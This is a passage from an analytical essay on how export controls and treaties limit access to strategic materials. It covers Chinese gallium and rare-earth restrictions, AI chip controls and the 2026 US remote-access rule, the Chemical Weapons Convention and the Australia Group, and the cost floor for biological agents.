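### Which Chinese controls are in force

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. It then added restrictions in stages and suspended some of them in November 2025, after Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea.

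| Date | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024, first clause | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
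| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, their compounds and magnets | In force, with general licences for selected exporters |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths or depend on Chinese technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. On 9 November the commerce ministry extended the rare earth suspension by two months without giving details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a similar extension for the other metals on 24 November. It quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the move a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

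An American company can therefore buy gallium from China again, with a licence, but the American armed forces and their suppliers can't. The October 2025 measures would have gone much further, giving China a say in trade between two other countries if the goods contained its rare earths. American export law already gives the United States a similar say over some goods made with American technology.

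China's government can restore the suspended rules at short notice. Two-month extensions during trade talks suggest that it values the rules as bargaining tools. Buyers can expect the scarcity to come and go as relations between the two governments change, even though the refineries stay the same.

### What a ban does to prices

Schnebele's figures for gallium and those in Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, show how the market changed after licensing began.

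| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, average price of US imports per kilogram | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Germanium metal, European price per kilogram | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |
| Chinese exports of germanium metal, January to September | 36,656 kg | 18,787 kg | 7,520 kg |
| US imports of germanium metal | 22,000 kg | 21,000 kg | 7,000 kg |
| US imports of gallium metal | 11,400 kg | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg |

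The last two rows show that American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in the year of the ban, while imports of gallium metal more than doubled, even though China had banned all gallium sales to the United States until November. Customs records list the country that shipped the metal, which may not be the country that produced it. Some of the gallium may have come from recycling or old stocks, but since China produces 99 per cent of new gallium, much of the rest was probably Chinese. A country will find it hard to enforce a ban on one customer while it still supplies that customer's trading partners.

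Prices inside China rose at first as well. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that the Chinese price rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, when stocks elsewhere were running down. But by spring 2026, according to the IEA, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, as did dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths used in magnets. Germanium cost almost three times as much.

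The gap between the Chinese and European prices of gallium is an unusually direct measure of *t*, the cost that law adds. If the Chinese price is *p* and the European price is 5*p*, then *t* is about 4*p*, apart from freight and other small costs. Most of what a European factory pays for gallium is therefore due to a licensing rule.

The cost of new refineries should limit how long such a gap can last. The IEA estimates that a refinery outside the dominant country costs from 20 per cent to more than 150 per cent more to build, and on average about 50 per cent more to run. A newcomer's total costs would be roughly 1.2 to 2.5 times the incumbent's, however they divide between building and running. These figures cover many minerals and may not fit gallium well, but they are far below a fivefold gap, so a new plant should make money at the prices of spring 2026.

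Investors hesitate because those prices may not last. China can lift a ban with a short announcement, and its spare capacity could then push the price below what a new plant needs. Investment in critical minerals as a whole fell by 9 per cent in 2025, despite high prices. Governments have had to take over much of the risk. Public funding commitments in advanced economies reached about $65 billion that year, more than four times the 2023 figure, though much of the money has yet to be paid out.

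An input's price is also a poor guide to the harm a shortage can do. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. Yet when Chinese magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production. They could easily have paid more for magnets, but they couldn't get enough of them quickly.

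### New plants and substitutes

In July 2026, Australia, Japan, the United States and the aluminium company Alcoa made a final decision to build a gallium plant in Western Australia (Venna, 2026, *Alcoa to build gallium plant at Wagerup refinery*). Work on the site had begun by late August. Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia* reports that the plant should eventually supply up to 10 per cent of the world's gallium.

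A Greek company, Metlen, plans to start producing gallium in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Metlen says this would cover Europe's present demand, but Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that European customers have been reluctant to sign long contracts. An American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output. Each European buyer has reason to hold back, because a long contract could leave it paying more than its competitors if China resumed normal sales, but their shared reluctance leaves them all exposed to the next ban.

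To produce germanium, Korea Zinc is building a dedicated plant at its refinery in Ulsan and plans a smelter in Tennessee, according to *How Korea Zinc's Onsan refinery is powering US critical minerals ambitions* (Lee, 2026). The US government has lent $150 million towards a plant in California that would separate the heavier rare earths, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026).

A country that lacks these industries can't quickly buy everything it needs to build them. The IEA found that production of very pure gallium depends on one or two specialised equipment makers. Outside China, only one firm supplies the equipment for an important process in making strong magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Buyers often wait several years for rare earth equipment. Once it arrives, engineers need tacit knowledge to adjust the process until the product meets the standards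 of aircraft or chip manufacturers. China has also begun to restrict exports of the equipment and technology, which makes it harder for other countries to start their own production.

Buyers can also use less of a restricted material or replace it. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government worked with manufacturers to reduce their needs, and total Japanese demand eventually fell to 30 per cent below its 2010 level. Silicon can replace gallium in some electronics, and a special glass can replace germanium in some infrared lenses. But Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium-based circuits in many defence uses, and substitutes for rare earths usually work less well.

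### How long a refining chokepoint lasts

If both gallium plants meet their targets, they will produce about 140 tonnes a year by around the end of the decade. That is twice the current demand for gallium metal in Europe and the United States, though both also import a good deal more gallium in wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The first new metal should arrive about four years after China introduced licensing. In a small market with several willing governments, a supplier can probably shut out a determined group of countries for four to six years.

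Ending the supplier's dominance takes much longer. The top country's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, and the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. At that pace of 1.5 percentage points a year, the share would not fall to half until the late 2040s. The 2010 dispute gave everyone ample warning, yet China still did 91 per cent of the refining in 2024, which is a reason for pessimism.

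Governments can protect themselves sooner by building up stocks. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed rare earth and magnet imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million a year. A state with a secret weapons programme would need a much smaller stock, because it would be supplying one project rather than a car industry. A metals chokepoint can therefore disrupt an economy for years but still do little to stop a government that prepares in advance.

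### Who can make an AI chip

AI chips are made mainly from silicon, the second most common element in the earth's crust after oxygen, at about 28 per cent by weight. The silicon in a chip costs almost nothing compared with the finished product, and a government could learn nothing from the price of silicon about who can train an advanced AI model.

The difficulty lies in printing billions of tiny switches on the silicon with very few errors. Each of the main steps has few suppliers.

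| Step | Who dominates it |
|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, an American company, with a few American rivals and Huawei in China |
| Building the machines that print the finest patterns | ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan, well ahead of Samsung and Intel |
| Making the fast memory that AI chips need | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States |

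The United States directly controls only part of the chip supply chain, but its rules also apply to many foreign products made with American technology. ASML's most advanced machines need a Dutch export licence, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. Restricting advanced chips therefore requires several governments to agree, whereas China can restrict gallium on its own. But the chip restrictions are harder to get around, because a newcomer would have to master every step in the chain. China has been trying to do this for years, with a large budget and many skilled engineers.

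### Where chips differ from uranium

Some researchers have suggested that governments could count and control chips to limit AI, as they do with uranium to limit nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, sets out the case. Developers need algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but computing power depends on physical chips, which a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. A developer of advanced models needs so many chips that the data centre is hard to hide. As with fissile material, very few facilities can do the hardest part of making chips.

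The similarities between chips and nuclear metals explain why chips became the main target of AI export controls, but only the nuclear limit rests on physics.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount a given capability needs | Changes little over time | Falls as chips and algorithms improve |
| Effect of age | Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years | Chips fall behind within a few years but keep working |
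| Use from another country | Impossible | Routine |
| Lawful users | Few, and mostly known to inspectors | Companies, universities and governments almost everywhere |

The first row does the most damage. Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that technical progress would erode control over chips, and a separate study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), measured how fast. They examined models built between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If *N*₀ chips of one type are enough today and *h* is the halving time, the number needed after a time *T* is

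$$N(T) = N_0 \times 2^{-T/h}$$

If the number of chips a model requires halves every eight months, a model that took 64,000 chips would take 1,000 four years later, even if the chips themselves did not improve. The study's range for the halving time, *h*, is wide, from 5 to 14 months, so the requirement could fall over four years by a factor of about 11 to nearly 800. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for dangerous abilities, and it assumes that a developer under embargo learns of the better methods.

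In the cost floor, the quantity *q* of chips keeps shrinking while the law raises *t*. Suppose export controls make each chip *k* times as expensive for some buyer. Better algorithms cancel the increase after

$$T = h \times \log_2 k$$

If controls multiplied the price by five, as they have for gallium in Europe, the effect on the cost of a fixed capability would disappear in about nineteen months at the central estimate, whereas no comparable process would offset controls on plutonium.

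The calculation is about reaching a fixed level of capability, but governments often care more about staying ahead. Better algorithms also help the leading companies, which have more chips to run them on, so export controls could preserve a lead indefinitely without keeping any particular capability out of reach. That is a serious benefit to a government worried about falling behind another country. For those who worry that a model above some level is dangerous in anyone's hands, the controls do little more than allow time to prepare defences.

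A rule that lists chips by performance covers a growing share of ordinary products as the industry advances, so officials must either raise the threshold or restrict goods that everybody uses. The nuclear suppliers face the same problem with their lists, but chips improve much faster than steel.

The last difference is that rivals can build their own factories. Huawei designs AI chips and Chinese factories make them, though with older machines and in smaller numbers than TSMC. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a chip-printing machine of a kind that only ASML sells. The prototype produced the light needed to print chips but had not yet made a working one. The official target for doing so was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.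 Chinese engineers may need less time because they already know that such a machine can work, as the Soviet Union knew that an atomic bomb could.

The first broad American controls began in 2022, and the first working chips would come in 2028 or 2030. That wait is comparable to the wait for new gallium, but large-scale production would probably not come until well into the 2030s. The controls also give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers who could not otherwise compete, just as China's gallium ban has led customers to a refinery in Greece.

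### The American rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department has tightened its chip controls since October 2022, though not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that treated groups of countries differently. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It then left companies unsure for eighteen months what would replace it.

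The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using data centres in other countries. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Southeast Asia as easily as on local ones, so a control that covers only shipments of chips misses much of what it was meant to prevent.

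The rule controls the chips rather than the computing service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. They also need one if the customers are subsidiaries of Chinese companies, or companies based in Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule sets a threshold for "significant" and counts linked data centres together.

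The rule also covers later changes of use. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need licences too, because of concern that chips sold there end up elsewhere, but the rule exempts many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

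Enforcing this will be difficult, mostly for non-technical reasons. Chips are small, valuable and legal for nearly everyone to own. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the customer, and sometimes about the customer's customer and that company's ultimate owner. American officials have few ways to check what happens inside a foreign data centre after delivery. The law firm also thinks some of the government's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal can be disputed, so a court may have to settle part of the rule's meaning.

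Early reports suggest that the rule will delay new Chinese AI models. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another laboratory, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model from November to 2027.

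These are expectations a week after the rule began, from people whose companies have a stake in how the policy looks. Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American AI companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation partly substitutes for chips, because the developer uses the results of computing that somebody else has paid for. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for distillation. The effect of the chip rule therefore depends partly on how well private companies guard another input, their models' answers.

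Chinese laboratories are also learning to work with less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If the claim holds up in use, a single redesign made up for a roughly threefold difference in size, although size is only one factor in how much computing power training takes.

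Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times reports that the price of renting one of Nvidia's leading chips fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. Rental prices move for many reasons, but a fall is what one would expect when a law shuts out a group of large customers. The chips are still there, and customers the law allows to use them can now rent them for slightly less.

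## What keeps chemical weapon precursors out of reach when industry can make them?

Even without export controls, a country that lacks advanced chip factories would need many years to build them. The same country might already make chemical weapon precursors, because ordinary chemical companies produce many of them for peaceful uses. The main elements involved are carbon, phosphorus, sulphur, fluorine and chlorine, which are all cheap and abundant. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and some of the other gases that killed soldiers in the First World War are now raw materials for plastics.

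Natural scarcity therefore adds very little to the cost floor. A chemical weapon also takes skilled people and suitable equipment, but a country with a modern chemical industry has both. For a legally barred buyer, most of the price of a precursor is *t*, the part that law and enforcement add.

Something close to the lapse test happened in the 1980s. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the *History* page of the Australia Group, a club of exporting governments, Iraq had obtained at least some of its precursors through legitimate trade. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but did not restrict who could make or sell the precursors. Few governments controlled their export, so Iraq could order them with its oil money.

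### A ban that depends on purpose

Governments closed much of this gap with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997. Its 193 members promise never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether members comply.

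The negotiators had to ban chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry, so they used a rule called the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on any list, unless someone made or holds it for a purpose the Convention permits, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack.

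Purpose is hard to prove, so the definition includes a second test. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, points out in its *Fundamental Provisions* that the types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the permitted purpose. A government that claims to be doing medical research but holds enough nerve agent for a war fails this test.

Chlorine is legal in a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench. The same rule covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

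### Three schedules

No inspectorate could check what every drum of chemicals in the world is for, so the Convention has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* and *Guide to Schedules* (2018) give the criteria for each list, which consider both how dangerous a chemical is and how much it is used commercially.

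| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical contents | Past chemical weapons and their close relatives | Risky chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Risky chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities |
| Lawful production | Only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, under a national cap | Allowed, with declarations above set thresholds | Allowed, with declarations above higher thresholds |
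| Sales to countries outside the Convention | Forbidden | Forbidden since 2000 | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

The schedules reflect industrial need as well as danger. Some Schedule 3 chemicals killed thousands of people in the First World War, but the rules for them are the lightest because so many companies need them. Chlorine is in no schedule. As with glass in Bostrom's story, restricting a material burdens everyone more when it has more honest buyers.

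### From a company's records to an inspection

Enforcement begins with each member country, which must pass laws that apply the ban to its own companies and citizens and set up a national authority to collect information from industry. The authority sends the OPCW an initial declaration and then annual ones, covering sites that handle scheduled chemicals above the thresholds.

Members also declare many plants that make no scheduled chemicals but could be adapted to do so. These include most larger producers of carbon-based chemicals, except plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. They matter because a factory that can switch products may be more useful to a secret programme than a drum of any one precursor.

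The exporting and importing countries both report international sales of scheduled chemicals. If one declares an export and the other declares no matching import, the OPCW can ask them to explain the difference. Many discrepancies turn out to be clerical, but double reporting makes it hard for a single dishonest government to keep a shipment out of the records.

Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites and compare what they find with the paperwork. For years the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, but it planned only 200 for each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at the adaptable plants that make no scheduled chemicals.

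A simple calculation shows how much such visits can deter. Suppose inspectors choose at random and visit a fraction *f* of the sites each year. The chance that a given site receives at least one visit in *n* years is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If *f* were 5 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one inspection in ten years would be about 40 per cent. In practice, inspectors visit the riskiest sites more often, so the manager of such a plant should expect to see them. But *f* is zero for a site that the government never declared, and a government planning to cheat will leave its weapons plant out of the declaration.

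To investigate suspected hidden sites, any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. No member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century, possibly because a failed challenge would embarrass the government that asked for it and because intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they learned about a site. The strongest tool in the treaty has therefore added little to *t* so far.

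### The Australia Group's export lists

Some governments began controlling precursors well before the Convention. After the UN's findings on Iraq in 1984, several countries introduced export licences, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to bring the rules into line, and 15 countries met in Brussels in June 1985. They became the Australia Group, which now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

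The Australia Group works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its lists cover precursors, biological agents and the equipment for making chemical and biological weapons. Under its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government should refuse an export if it judges that the goods are for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Officials consider the buyer's record, the middlemen, the plausibility of the stated use and the export controls of every country along the route. They must also be satisfied that nobody will resell the goods to a third country without proper control.

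Like the nuclear suppliers, members follow a catch-all rule and a no-undercut rule. But the no-undercut rule, their firmest commitment, covers only listed items, so it doesn't apply to refusals under the catch-all. If one government blocks the sale of an unlisted chemical because it distrusts the buyer, members share information about the refusal, but a second government may still approve the same sale without consulting the first.

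Countries outside the Australia Group have long resented it. IDSA (2008), an Indian defence institute, described it as an informal and somewhat secretive body that many regarded as a Western club. India has since changed its position, and in 2018 it became the newest member. Albania and Montenegro promised in 2025 to follow the group's rules without joining, and many other countries use its lists in their national laws.

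The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, written around 2000, concedes that nobody can establish the effect of the group's controls "in an absolute manner". It claims that they raised costs, closed some sources, pushed some programmes towards less efficient methods and may have led some governments to lose interest, though it names none. It also accepts that export licensing alone "cannot be a complete barrier" in the longer term. This is an interested party's account, but the admission is believable because it runs against the group's interest.

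### What a list can miss

A list covers only substances that somebody knows about and considers worth controlling. The Soviet Union developed a group of nerve agents called Novichoks during the Cold War. A former Soviet chemist publicly described the programme in the 1990s, but the Convention's schedules did not include the agents. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

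In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after handling a discarded container of the poison.

| Date | Step towards listing |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose an addition to Schedule 1 |
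| April 2019 | Russia objects to that proposal, and Burundi objects to a rival Russian one |
| November 2019 | The members' annual conference adopts both by consensus |
| June 2020 | The additions take effect |

The process ended 27 months after the attack and more than 23 years after the treaty took effect. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the joint proposal and its adoption. CBW Events (2019), a series of daily reports on the meeting, explains that the objections sent both proposals to the full conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition after the others accepted its own proposal for further chemicals. Russia, which Britain accused of the attack, thus helped decide what went on the list and when. These were the first changes to the schedules in the treaty's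 history.

The members added five families of compounds, according to Chemistry World. An OPCW guide to the schedules explains that a family covers many related chemicals without naming each one. The lists are therefore much broader than their length suggests. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 from the new parts of Schedule 1.

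But a listed family can still leave out similar chemicals. In August 2020, less than three months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. Broader families would cover more poisons, but also more useful compounds, whose makers would then have to file declarations. A potential poisoner can also learn from each new entry that experts take the substance seriously, which gives governments a reason to stay quiet about what they know.

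The general purpose criterion made both poisonings violations of the Convention regardless of the schedules. But because the agents were unlisted, no government had to declare work on them, and inspectors had no name to look for in a plant's records. That probably made little difference to the attackers, since a state with a secret assassination programme would have been unlikely to declare it. Delays in updating the schedules do more harm to the work of customs officers, exporters and company chemists, who check names against a document and have no means of judging a stranger's purpose.

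Chlorine has the opposite problem, because its dangers are well known but it is too common to list. The schedules work best for chemicals between these extremes, whose dangers are known and which are uncommon enough to track.

### Artificial intelligence and the lists

Software that predicts the properties of chemicals could make control lists outdated sooner by helping people find harmful substances that no government has listed. It could also help officials judge whether an unlisted chemical resembles a listed one, or notice odd patterns in thousands of declarations. The OPCW has been studying both possibilities. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, and a temporary group of experts began work in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

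The group published its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. A presentation of the report, OPCW (2026), lists four subgroups, which covered the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals; the quality and protection of data; the combining of data from different sources; and simulation and training. The experts also considered how to govern the technology and what signs might reveal misuse.

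A design on a computer still has to be made into a weapon, so AI weakens the schedules more directly than it weakens the rest of the system. The slow response is a concern, though. The group took over a year to report on a technology that changed greatly in the meantime, and the members took 13 months to adopt the 2018 proposal even though they had already seen the poison used. If new candidates appeared every few months, schedules updated at that pace could not keep up, and enforcement would have to rely more on purpose, behaviour and equipment.

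### The destroyed stockpile and the hidden one

The Convention's greatest success is the destruction of the stockpiles that governments declared, which totalled 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student conferences. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of this. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's extended deadline. Inspectors verified the work, and no other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction.

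The total includes only what governments declared, and declarations can leave out a lot, as Syria's did. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria joined the Convention within weeks and later handed over its declared chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But Syrian forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018.

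From 2014, inspectors found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration and listed 26 unresolved issues. By May 2026 they had settled only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They could show that the declaration was wrong, but they couldn't find what was missing while President Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the sites and the witnesses.

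Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

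Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production site, two storage sites and munitions that the old government had hidden. Its foreign minister said in October that the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs in August, the first such munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision in Syria since 2014. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported his statement in Arabic in *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026).

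Syria's account of its chemical weapons may never be complete. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them, and the Syrian army is investigating. Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. Members nevertheless restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. They had originally required Syria to resolve every issue first, but in November 2025 they allowed the executive council to consider partial progress. That was a reasonable way to reward a cooperative government, but it also shows that the penalty, like the crime, depends on what other governments think of the government in power.

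### What has held governments back?

Access to precursors does not seem to have determined which governments used chemical weapons, so scarcity is probably not the main restraint.

| Case | Could the government get the materials? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Main powers in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes, they held large stocks | Did not use them on the battlefield |
| Iraq, 1980s | Yes, partly through ordinary trade | Used them repeatedly |
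| Syria, 2013–14 | Yes, it had its own stocks | Gave up what it declared |
| Syria, 2017–18 | Yes, sarin as well as common chlorine | Used them again |
| Industrial countries today | Yes, many could make them | Mostly have no known programme |

A lack of materials did not decide the outcome in any of these cases. The table shows that supply can't explain most of the restraint among industrial countries. It cannot show that export controls are useless, because if a government abandoned a programme for lack of precursors, there would be no attack to record.

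Chemical weapons have limited military value, which explains some of the restraint. According to the Australia Group's *Objectives of the Group*, gas caused over a million casualties in the First World War and about 100,000 deaths. That is roughly 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. Masks and training protect an army fairly well, and the wind can carry gas back to the side that released it. Russia and the United States gave up weapons that they could replace with more useful ones, which must have made the treaty easier to accept. Civilians have no such protection, however, so these military drawbacks do little to restrain a government attacking its own towns and are irrelevant to an assassin.

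Fear of punishment had a clear effect in 2013, when Syria surrendered its declared stocks to avoid threatened American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). But Syria gave up only the stocks that foreigners could count. The United States bombed Syria after the 2017 chemical attack, yet the Douma attack followed a year later. Iraq went almost unpunished for its chemical weapons in the 1980s, when many governments preferred it to Iran.

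Powerful countries have even less to fear. A British public inquiry into Dawn Sturgess's death reported in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the Salisbury operation, which Russia denies. In 2017, Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria. The next year, OPCW members voted to create their own team, which no single country can veto but which has no power to arrest the people it identifies.

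The effect of the norm against chemical weapons is the hardest to measure, since sanctions and bombing also back it up. The best sign that the norm exists is that governments lie about breaking it. Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons, even when few people believed the denials, and Russia denies it too. Such a norm seems to restrain governments strongly when their survival is not at stake. It had less effect on Assad, who was losing a civil war.

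Legal restraint can also weaken in borderline cases. According to Australia Group (2026), three successive OPCW reports have confirmed the use of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Convention lets police use these chemicals but forbids them as a method of warfare. The group also expressed grave concern about the alleged use of chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical that farmers use to treat soil, and asked all countries to control its export strictly. Such controls will barely affect a country at war that has a large chemical industry.

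Supply controls should hinder private groups more than governments, because a government can issue its own licences and order its factories to make the precursors, while a private group has to get past a seller, a customs officer or the police. Japan had no law specifically against making or possessing sarin when the religious group Aum Shinrikyo used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. It passed one the following month. The group had money and trained chemists but killed far fewer people than it had hoped, so a lack of skill limited the harm where the law had not. The Islamic State, which used mustard agent in Syria in 2015, held territory where no licensing authority could reach it.

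Chemical attacks by private groups are too rare to show how much precursor laws help prevent them. The effects of drug precursor laws are easier to measure because the illegal trade is far larger. It seems that supply controls slow governments' chemical weapons programs and expose some of their purchases, but that governments decide whether to go ahead on political grounds. For small groups, these controls and a lack of skill may well be the main barriers.

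Somebody has to keep paying for enforcement. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The halt came in the year that inspectors finally reached Assad's hidden bombs, when they had yet to visit most of the suspected sites.

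## What is left to control in biology when the materials are common?

A chemical factory uses up more precursors with every batch, so a government that controls precursors can at least limit how much the factory makes. Living things copy themselves. A yeast cell builds more yeast from sugar, salts and water, and a virus makes the cells it infects produce more virus. If a population starts with *N*₀ organisms, doubles every *d* hours and has enough food, its size after *t* hours is

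$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Baker's yeast grows exponentially, doubling about every two hours in good conditions, so one cell can have some 4,000 descendants after a day and 17 million after two. A baker can keep one culture going for decades on flour and water. Tritium decays by the same formula with a minus sign in the exponent, so a government has to keep paying to replace its supply.

The accounting that the IAEA uses for nuclear material also fails for microbes, because they reproduce. Inspectors weigh plutonium and ask where any missing amount went. Weighing a culture of microbes would be of very little use, because someone could take a speck too small to notice and grow it into as much as the original.

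The cost floor is very low in biology because nutrients have a tiny price, *p*, and organisms can be copied, which reduces the quantity needed, *q*, to a single specimen, as Joy feared. Four things can still be hard to get.

| What someone needs | What makes it scarce | What governments can control |
|---|---|---|
| A starting sample | A few organisms survive only in laboratories, but many still live in nature | Who may keep, use and transfer it |
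| The genetic sequence | Very little once scientists have published it | Very little after publication |
| A means of turning the sequence into DNA | Specialised companies sell the DNA and the machines that make it | Orders, customers and machines |
| Skill | It takes years of practice | Research funding and access to some laboratories |

Nobody needs all four, because a sequence and the means to turn it into DNA can sometimes replace the sample. The cost floor is then the cheaper of two routes:

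$$F = \min(A + S_A,\; B + S_B)$$

Here *A* is the difficulty of getting a sample, *B* is the difficulty of getting the sequence and the DNA, and each *S* is the difficulty of acquiring the skill that the route requires. For most of history the second route did not exist, so a government that controlled every sample of an organism controlled all access to it.

### Smallpox after eradication

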